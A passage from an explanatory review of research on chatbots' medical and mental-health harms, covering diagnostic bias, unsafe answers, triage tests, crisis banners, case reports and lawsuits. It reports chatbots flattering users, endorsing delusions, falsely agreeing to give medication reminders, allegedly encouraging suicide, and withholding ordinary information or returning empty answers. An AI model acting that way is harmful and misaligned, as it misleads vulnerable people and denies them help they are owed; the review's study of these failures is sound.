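| They miss anorexia in poorer patients | Diagnosed it less often in poorer patients |
| They diagnose depression more readily in women | Diagnosed it more often in men |
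| They overlook depression in Black patients and diagnose schizophrenia instead | Diagnosed depression much more often in Black patients |

A reversal is not necessarily an improvement. The models' tendency could benefit Black patients whose depression a doctor might overlook, but those with an eating disorder could lose the right treatment. To find out whether clinicians or models are fairer overall, researchers would need to give both the same cases, but McCalla and colleagues tested only models.

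One reason to worry more about a model's bias than a doctor's is that people may not escape it by switching to another chatbot. A second doctor may have different prejudices from the first, but all ten models leaned the same way on depression in Black patients, and the eight that Sankar and colleagues tested showed similar stigma toward the same conditions.

A model's bias is easier to measure than a doctor's. Researchers can give a chatbot the same case a thousand times, changing only the patient's race, whereas a doctor would notice the repetition. They can also repeat the test after each update and compare the results, as long as the company keeps the old version available. When McCalla and colleagues went back to check whether a technical setting had affected their results, they could retest only eight of the ten models because Anthropic had already retired the other two, both versions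 of Claude.

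## Wrong and unsafe medical information

A chatbot can treat all patients alike and still give them bad medical advice. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer that Google's Gemini gave in late 2024 to someone asking what to do after a miscarriage. Gemini called miscarriage "a heartbreaking experience" and covered physical care, emotional healing, memorialising the loss and future pregnancies. But it didn't list the signs that call for emergency care or mention a follow-up scan to check for tissue left in the womb, which can cause a dangerous infection.

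### Five kinds of wrong answer

The miscarriage answer failed by omission, but medical answers also go wrong in four other ways. The examples below come from chatbots' answers in the same paper or from its instructions for grading them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The chatbot states something that was never true | A mother with herpes can feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast |
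| Outdated advice | It repeats advice that doctors have since replaced | Sleeping pills are the first treatment to try for insomnia |
| Omission of a warning | It leaves out something the person needs to know to stay safe | Tips for giving up alcohol don't mention that withdrawal can be dangerous |
| False reassurance | It makes a possibly serious problem sound harmless | A list of the signs of heartburn implies that the pain can't be coming from the heart |
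| Acceptance of a false premise | It answers the question as asked, although the question may rest on a mistake | Advice on "pregnancy sciatica" never raises the possibility of early labour |

False reassurance can lead a user to dismiss a justified worry, whereas an omission only leaves her uninformed. Accepting a false premise resembles sycophancy, but it can happen without any pressure from the user. Someone who types "pregnancy sciatica", for example, isn't insisting on that diagnosis and might welcome a different one.

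These failures have different causes. Fabrication happens because LLMs produce likely text, and a made-up drug interaction can look as likely as a real one. Outdated advice persists because old recommendations have had years longer than new ones to spread across the internet. Omissions often happen because a chatbot answers without first asking for details. If it doesn't know whether a feverish child is four weeks or four years old, it gives general advice, which leaves out that a fever in a baby under three months is an emergency. False reassurance can come from focusing too much on common causes. Most sudden changes in bowel habits have harmless causes, and Llama's explanation of them listed diet, stress, travel and infections but not cancer. When a question rests on a false premise, such as mistaking labour for sciatica, its wording makes the LLM more likely to write about sciatica than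 labour.

Omissions and false premises are probably the hardest errors for a patient to notice. She can look up an invented reference, and outdated advice may conflict with a leaflet from her clinic. But she can't spot a missing warning unless she already knows about it. If she supplied the false premise herself, an answer that builds on it seems to confirm it.

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, point out that software that screens finished replies also can't catch a question the chatbot never asked, because the reply contains no harmful text. Their model, which Google DeepMind trained for psychiatric interviews, still missed at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews.

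### A physician-led test of everyday questions

Draelos and colleagues studied how often chatbots make such mistakes with the questions people type into a search engine. They collected 222 questions that ask for advice, 75 about internal medicine, 73 about children's health and 74 about women's health. Most were short and gave no background, such as "How do you treat white patches?"

Between September and December 2024, the researchers entered each question on the public websites of four chatbots and collected 888 answers. Fifteen physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The same physician graded all four answers to a given question, so a strict grader could not put just one chatbot at a disadvantage.

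An answer was acceptable if it matched what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. Otherwise it was problematic, and the physician recorded one or more reasons: it was unsafe, contained false or outdated content, lacked important information, omitted a critical question about the patient's history, or was badly written.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Average rating (1 to 5) |
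|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3 (nearly all answers from version 3.1) | 43.2% | 3.38 |

The share of unsafe answers, those that could harm a patient who followed them, ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o, with Llama at 13.1%. The differences between Claude and both Llama and GPT-4o were statistically significant.

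The chatbots' most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history, which Amelung and colleagues also saw in longer conversations. The physicians recorded this fault only when it spoiled the answer. Otherwise they would have recorded it for nearly every answer, because the chatbots almost never asked anything before giving advice.

All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions, and all four failed on nine, including how to stop heart palpitations and what to do about bleeding in pregnancy. On the other 133 questions, only some of the chatbots did well. Asking a second chatbot could therefore often expose a bad answer, but the patient would still have to work out which answer to believe.

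Only one physician graded each answer, so some of the verdicts may be idiosyncratic. Some were certainly strict. One physician marked down GPT-4o's advice about a child who had swallowed a penny because it didn't check that the object really was a penny. A button battery looks similar and needs urgent removal, so checking is worthwhile even if a parent who saw the coin go down might find the question pointless.

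The researchers did not grade any answers written by doctors. They argue that doctors would give unsafe advice far less than 5% of the time, since they usually know the patient and can see the medical record. That is plausible for a patient's own doctor but untested. Their estimate of more than two million unsafe answers a month in the United States is rough, because it applies the 5% rate to all 43 million people thought to ask chatbots medical questions each month. The test used only questions that seek advice, which the researchers chose because bad answers to them can do the most damage. All four models are now about two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

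### Advice that is safe for most people

Much of the unsafe advice in the test would have been fine for a different patient. Several chatbots recommended water for a child with constipation or a cough, which is sensible for a six-year-old but can kill a young baby. Gemini suggested potassium-rich foods to lower blood pressure, but in people with chronic kidney disease these can raise blood potassium enough to stop the heart.

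Tessa, a chatbot offered by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) in the United States, became the best-known case of unsafe medical advice from a chatbot in 2023. NEDA was closing its human helpline and planned to keep Tessa available. An activist who had recovered from an eating disorder then published Tessa's advice to her, which included counting calories and weighing herself regularly. Doctors often give such advice to people who want to lose weight, but it can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline at the end of May.

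Tessa, which people often cite as a failure of generative AI, began as a scripted program that researchers designed to help prevent eating disorders. In a randomised trial with 700 women, it reduced their concerns about weight and shape. The researchers' script contained no diet advice. NPR reported in 2023 that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had since added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Cass said its contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive denied that anyone had told the charity about it. The diet advice probably came from that feature, though the public accounts don't establish which model generated it. The trial therefore tested a different program from the one people were using in 2023.

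### When people use the chatbot themselves

In the tests described so far, researchers wrote the questions and physicians read the answers. In HELP-Med, an experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues, members of the public did both. They first reported it in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). The 95% and 35% figures that Happiful reported come from this experiment, as do the conversations that Amelung and colleagues analysed.

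Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for many was a search engine. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

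| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people using chatbots did no better than the comparison group at choosing a level of care, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition.

Participants often left out important symptoms, and the chatbots did not always ask for them. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the signs of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even so, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, about twice as often as participants did in their final answers. Much of the information was therefore lost after the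 chatbot had provided it. The chatbots usually suggested several conditions, and participants had no good way to choose between them.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with simulated patients, which did better than the real people. This is a reason to doubt any test of medical advice that uses only simulated users.

People in real pain might describe it more fully than these role-players did, or might be too frightened to read carefully. The three models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But better medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem, since the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario.

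### Deciding how urgent a problem is

Choosing a level of care is a form of triage, which means sorting patients by how soon they need help. Under-triage means recommending care that is too slow, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care than the patient needs. Under-triage is usually more dangerous, but over-triage wastes money and fills emergency departments.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot soon afterwards with 60 invented cases. They wrote 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. The chatbot had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see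 one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of its 64 answers about clear emergencies, or 52%. This figure drew wide attention but is based on only two conditions, each described with and without test results. One was a severe asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers.

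In its explanations of the asthma cases, the chatbot identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough. It then discounted this sign because he was "still speaking in full sentences", and recommended waiting.

Recommendations also changed more often when family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two levels of care were reasonable, the share that changed rose from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the acceptable range, but real patients may well repeat this kind of false reassurance to a chatbot.

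Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test resembled an exam. The test's instructions told the chatbot to pick a letter and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team gave the basic version of each of the 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region.

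| Format | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer by letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |

The models did worst in the format closest to everyday use. But every under-triaged prose answer was in the 24-to-48-hour category, and the typical advice was to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models usually told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A physician on the team judged such answers safe, but disagreed that the asthma cases clearly belonged in the emergency department, because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose labels came from three physicians using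 published guidelines, believe that no experienced clinician would delay care in such cases.

The reply shows convincingly that 52% is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. Its defence of the prose answers is weaker, because advice such as "go if your ketones are high" leaves the patient to apply it. In HELP-Med, people often failed to use correct information the chatbot had given them. A chatbot that waits for the ketone reading before giving a firm answer might avoid this problem, but neither test allowed a second message.

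Other tests from 2026 found lower rates of under-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, March 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 invented psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 answers (5.5%). In these answers, they often noticed that the person was getting much worse but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. Of all their errors, 97% were over-triage. When a case needed an appointment within a week, they chose the right level only 20% of the time and usually recommended something more urgent.

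The chatbots also rated their confidence as high in 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a patient would learn very little by asking a chatbot whether it was sure. The messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every relevant fact. People in a psychiatric emergency are unlikely to write messages this long and complete, so the true rate of missed emergencies may be higher.

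Two smaller comparisons suggest that the choice of chatbot still matters. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested chatbots on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk cases in 4 of 50 answers, compared with 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), under-triage rates were 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. When the situation called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4.

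### The inconsistent crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, in 16 versions each. The banner appeared for only four of the descriptions. It did not appear in any of the 160 answers to the other ten.

One case described a 27-year-old man who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had thought of a method and was asking for help. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but never when the researchers added normal blood test results. Normal results do not make a suicidal person safer, and in both versions the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The banner also appeared more reliably for a person who had not thought about a method than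 for people who had, although having a method in mind usually signals greater danger.

The criticism by Fraile Navarro and colleagues affects this result less, because nobody has to interpret whether a banner appeared. The exam-like instructions could still have influenced the system that triggers the banner, and OpenAI may have changed that system since. But a safeguard that disappears when someone pastes in their lab results could easily fail in ordinary use, because people use the product to explain lab results.

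### How newer models score

OpenAI has developed its own test, HealthBench, which consists of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Each rubric gives points for things a good answer should include and takes points away for specified mistakes:

score = (points for good items met − points for mistakes made) / total points for good items

A rubric for the miscarriage question might give 10 points for listing the signs of an emergency, 6 for mentioning a follow-up scan and 4 for acknowledging the loss, and subtract 8 for telling the woman she needs no further care. An answer that only acknowledged the loss would score 4 out of a possible 20, or 20%. If it also told her she needed no further care, it would score −4, or −20%.

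OpenAI's charts for GPT-5, launched in 2025, show a large improvement over GPT-4o, the model used in both HELP-Med and the study by Draelos and colleagues. The last two rows of the table are error rates, so lower is better.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5, standard | GPT-5, with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench score | 32.0% | 54.3% | 67.2% |
| Score on the hardest conversations | 0.0% | 25.5% | 46.2% |
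| Invented facts in the hardest conversations | 15.8% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Errors in urgent situations | 20.6% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and found that those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, were better overall and missed warning signs less often than the physicians' answers. This casts doubt on the assumption by Draelos and colleagues that doctors would do much better, at least when a doctor doesn't know the patient. OpenAI also reports that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it does not give the rate itself, so the remaining number of errors could be large or small. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about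 health, so even a rare error would reach many of them.

OpenAI designed these tests and chose what to publish. In September 2026, it revised the HealthBench results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had set up the test incorrectly.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that clinicians identified as concerning mental health. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for the lead with scores of 61% to 63%, but they scored between 38% and 42% on the 119 hardest conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scored 18% on the full set and zero on the hardest conversations.

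The newest models scored lower than some older ones. Kimi K3 scored 57%, about six points below Kimi K2.6, and Claude Fable 5 scored 59%, three points below Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored slightly below GPT-5.5, but that gap may be too small to be real. Flathers and colleagues conclude that general progress doesn't automatically make models better at conversations about mental health. However, the pattern comes from only three model families, and a model that writes shorter answers could lose points without giving worse advice.

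Claude Opus 5 returned an empty answer in ten conversations, most of which were about psychiatric medicines or with users who wrote as clinicians. An empty answer to a question about a side effect is also an omission, but the user can easily notice it.

An answer can lose points for leaving out something useful but not essential, so a score of 62% doesn't mean that 38% of the answers were wrong. A high score doesn't guarantee safety either. Draelos and colleagues point out that HealthBench penalises only the unsafe statements its physicians thought to list, and that there is no limit to the ways of giving bad medical advice. HealthBench-Psych includes only 19 conversations mainly about suicide or self-harm, compared with 112 about mental health around pregnancy and birth, so its overall score is a poor measure of how well chatbots handle crises.

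### Whether a caring tone makes wrong answers more convincing

The warmth of the miscarriage answer might make readers less cautious. A grieving woman who feels understood may be less likely to wonder what the chatbot left out.

*Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* (Ranisch and Haltaufderheide, 2024) describes tests of Pepper, a humanoid robot running a commercial elderly-care app that used ChatGPT. Speaking German, testers asked it directly to remind them to take their medication. It agreed in all 154 completed attempts, although the app had no reminder function. When testers explored the robot's functions freely, it agreed in 28 of 36 conversations to remind them to take ibuprofen with torasemide, a diuretic, without warning that the two drugs interact.

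In another set of conversations, beginning with a question such as "Who are you?", the robot always introduced itself as friendly and supportive. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide argue that this invites the kind of trust people place in a carer. An older person who trusted the robot might stop using a pill box or asking a nurse, and would discover the mistake only after missing a dose. However, the testers were not patients, and the study did not measure whether the introduction made anyone trust the robot more.

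People do trust wrong medical answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and from an LLM. Participants rated the LLM's answers about as highly as the doctors', even when physicians had judged the LLM's answers inaccurate. The experiment did not compare warm and neutral versions of the same answer, so fluent writing or detail, rather than warmth, could explain the result.

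There is also some evidence against a simple link between warmth and trust. In the clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues, physicians rated AMIE's empathy very highly, yet most patients did not describe it as honest and trustworthy.

Without a direct test, the claim that a caring tone makes errors more persuasive is plausible but unproven. Such a test would show people correct and wrong versions of an answer, each in a warm and a neutral tone, and record which advice they would follow. If warmth made people more willing to follow only the wrong advice, it would be impairing their judgment. If it made them equally more willing to follow correct and wrong advice, its overall effect would depend on how often the chatbot was right.

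Warmth can harm patients even if it doesn't affect how much they trust a chatbot. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer made more medical errors, so a patient who trusted a warm chatbot and a neutral one equally would still get more wrong answers from the warm one.

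## From a bad answer to an injury

A bad answer does no damage if the person ignores it or checks it with a nurse. The argument that chatbots' failures injure people's health depends on four premises:

1. Chatbots give bad replies in real use as well as in tests.
2. Those replies reach vulnerable people.
3. The replies change what those people believe, feel or do.
4. The people end up worse off than they would have been without the chatbot.

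There is good evidence for the first two premises, some for the third and very little for the fourth.

### What researchers have studied

Diel and colleagues published the broadest survey of this research, a scoping review, in August 2026. They found 3,137 records and included 119 articles on how LLM chatbots might harm mental health.

| Topic | Articles | Main type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | All conceptual |
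| Mental health support | 29 | 18 vignette or benchmark studies |
| Relying on chatbots to think | 15 | Interviews, correlations and a few experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies at a single point in time |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six conceptual articles and one benchmark |

The review lists 22 types of risk and harm, including invented facts, emotional dependence, privacy breaches and the sudden shutdown of a service that people depend on. The list comes entirely from the 32 conceptual articles, whose authors argued that these problems could happen but did not measure them. The list is therefore a guide to what to look for, and many of the items may be rare.

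Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet researched whether inappropriate replies worsen users' mental health. The best evidence they found is for a harm that matters to students but isn't an illness. In some experiments, people who had handed a mental task to a chatbot did worse on later tasks.

The review deliberately left out studies of benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It also included preprints and did not grade the quality of the studies.

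### Bad replies in real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a purpose-built mental health chatbot, and compared test results with what happened in ordinary use. Ash can offer crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier checks users' messages and shows a crisis banner when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm.

The researchers took 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share them. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed. They found three cases in which someone at risk of self-harm received no crisis resources, and no such cases involving a risk of suicide.

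Three in 20,000 is 0.015%, but most of those users never mentioned self-harm or suicide. Counting only the conversations that the judge flagged is fairer and gives a failure rate of 0.38%, which implies about 800 flagged conversations.

Ash did worse in simulated tests than in actual use, so tests may exaggerate how often a chatbot fails in practice. In the tests, its failure rates on questions about suicide and self-harm ranged from 0.4% to 11.3%, while those of general-purpose models ranged from 29% to 54%. The highest figure in each range comes from a test that counted any direct answer as a failure. GPT-5 always answered the questions that clinicians considered very low risk, while Ash answered about 5% of them, so some of Ash's advantage came from withholding ordinary information.

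Stamatis and colleagues describe the 0.38% as a lower bound. The judge and the classifier could both miss the same indirect hint, and the psychologists did not review conversations that neither had flagged. The researchers also checked only whether crisis resources appeared, not whether the rest of the reply was good. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a false belief about being persecuted. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. The researchers measured the potential for harm and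 did not follow the users afterwards.

These studies and the chat logs from people with delusions leave little doubt that chatbots give bad replies outside tests. How often they do so is much less certain, because it depends on the product, the topic and what the researchers count as bad.

### Who receives them

Many vulnerable people use chatbots, as the survey of German psychotherapy patients showed. OpenAI estimates that each week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, have conversations that contain what the company calls "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" (NPR, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026).

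Some accounts, including the scoping review, describe the 0.15% more broadly as users who show signs of severe distress, but someone can be severely distressed without planning suicide. OpenAI gave a separate estimate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures come from the company's own classifiers, and Diel and colleagues note that nobody has independently verified them. The figures also cover a single week, so the number of people affected over a year is probably higher.

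The estimates show that people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT put them in danger or answered them badly.

### Whether replies change people

Experiments show that a chatbot's agreement can influence people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better. The experiments measured attitudes toward a quarrel shortly after the chat, so they don't show that the chatbot's agreement led to injury.

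People don't always follow a chatbot's advice. In the HELP-Med experiment, many participants failed to use correct information the chatbot gave them. Some people presumably also ignore bad advice, so we can't calculate the number of injuries directly from the rate of unsafe answers.

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. They found 38 whose notes described chatbot use with potentially harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions. This is probably an undercount, since clinicians record chatbot use only if they hear about it and think it matters. But a note that a patient's delusions worsened while he used a chatbot doesn't establish whether the chatbot use or the worsening came first.

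Shutting down a chatbot can also hurt its users. The scoping review describes interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app whose makers shut it down. Users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion in another app. The cause of the distress is fairly clear here because it followed a single event that the users identified. The interviews can't show how long the grief lasted or how many other users felt it.

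### Dependence and distress

Many studies have found that people who depend emotionally on chatbots are lonelier, more anxious or more depressed. Dependence here means something like an addiction, with craving, withdrawal or neglect of other parts of life. In one survey that Diel and colleagues describe, 76% of 1,000 users had light to moderate dependence. That figure is hard to interpret because researchers adapted many dependence questionnaires from ones about smartphones or social media and have not checked them against clinical assessments. Some questionnaires also don't separate emotional dependence from relying on a chatbot for work.

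The link between dependence and distress has at least three possible explanations. Heavy use could make people lonelier, lonely people could use chatbots more, or something else, such as losing a job, could cause both. Surveys that question people only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

A study of 3,843 adolescents, *AI Technology Panic* (2024), questioned the same people twice. In simplified form, the researchers estimated two equations:

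later dependence = a × earlier dependence + b × earlier distress

later distress = c × earlier distress + d × earlier dependence

The researchers found that adolescents' anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. This fits the idea that distress leads to dependence, rather than the reverse. The adolescents' wish to escape their problems explained part of the link.

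This result counts against the idea that dependence on AI commonly makes teenagers anxious or depressed. It doesn't show that dependence is harmless, because the equations describe an average, and a few teenagers could have got much worse without affecting the result. Two surveys can also miss an effect that appears and fades between them or takes years to develop. The surveys also covered AI in general, not only companion chatbots.

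Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI came closer to testing cause and effect in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with 981 participants. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

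According to Diel and colleagues, the conditions assigned in the randomised trial had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The trial doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, because the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and conversation. People who were already getting lonelier may have talked to the chatbot for longer. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one.

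Both studies therefore suggest that distress leads people to use chatbots heavily, but neither rules out that heavy use also harms them. Even if distress comes first, dependence on a chatbot could keep a person unwell by replacing friends or treatment.

### Case reports of illness

In a case report, clinicians describe one patient they examined. The report can establish that the patient was ill and often what the illness was, but because it covers only one patient, it can rarely show what would have happened otherwise.

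The best-known report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), describes poisoning with bromide, a substance doctors once used as a sedative. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He became more paranoid and began to hallucinate, and doctors admitted him to a psychiatric unit. Once he improved, he explained that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months.

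The evidence that bromide made the man ill is strong, because tests showed a very high level in his blood and bromide is known to cause hallucinations and paranoia. The evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it is weaker, because it rests on his own account and the doctors never saw the conversation. When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The man may have asked about cleaning products or chemistry and applied the answer to his food.

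Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) report a less unusual danger in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*. A 63-year-old man developed double vision after a heart procedure and asked ChatGPT about it. The answer reassured him, and he waited before going to hospital. Doctors there diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. The evidence does not fully support the title's claim that ChatGPT caused the delay, because many people delay seeking care for such symptoms without asking a chatbot.

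Psychosis is harder to trace than poisoning because no blood test can identify its cause. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors could read the chat logs, which showed the chatbot telling her she wasn't crazy. Her lack of sleep, prescribed stimulant, and history of depression and anxiety could each have contributed. She recovered with treatment but relapsed after stopping her antipsychotic medicine, again while sleeping too little and using a chatbot.

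The logs are strong evidence that the chatbot endorsed her belief, but they can't show whether she would have developed psychosis without the chatbot. The term "AI psychosis" obscures this difference because it could mean that a chatbot started the illness, worsened an existing one, or merely supplied the subject of a delusion, as the radio might have in the 1950s.

### Deaths and injuries in lawsuits

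Most of the deaths people associate with chatbots are known from lawsuits. A complaint gives the plaintiffs' version of events. It may quote real chat logs, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose the extracts, and the defendant can dispute them.

Megan Garcia filed the first widely reported case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters, had caused his death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denied in a court filing that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's rules of use.

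Both sides could be right about what the same conversations contain. Tests of crisis replies have shown that a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a hotline and still write things that make a person's situation worse.

More suits followed in November 2025 on behalf of seven people, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs claimed OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. In a later case, the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas that led to his son's suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says the boy had no history of mental health problems. That would make a prior illness a less likely explanation, but the claim comes from one side of the case, and families often don't know how unwell someone was.

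Other plaintiffs blame chatbots for delusions. Connecticut police say Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). The police account does not establish that the chatbot played a part. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Nobody disputes that his illness came first, so the question is whether the chatbot made it worse.

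Two lawsuits concern medical advice from ChatGPT. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking the medicine that controlled her seizures, and that this contributed to her death. No court has tested the claim (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

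Causation may be easier to assess in the epilepsy case than in a suicide. Stopping an anti-seizure medicine is known to be dangerous, and a court could check the chat log to see whether the chatbot proposed a schedule for stopping. The court would still need to know why the woman wanted to stop and whether she would have stopped anyway.

### What the courts have decided

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which was compiled from court dockets and the websites of state attorneys general. The main group of cases against OpenAI was still in progress, according to reports from 1 December.

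The most important ruling so far came in the Garcia case in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined, at that stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as an alleged lack of age checks. At this point in a case, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support valid claims.

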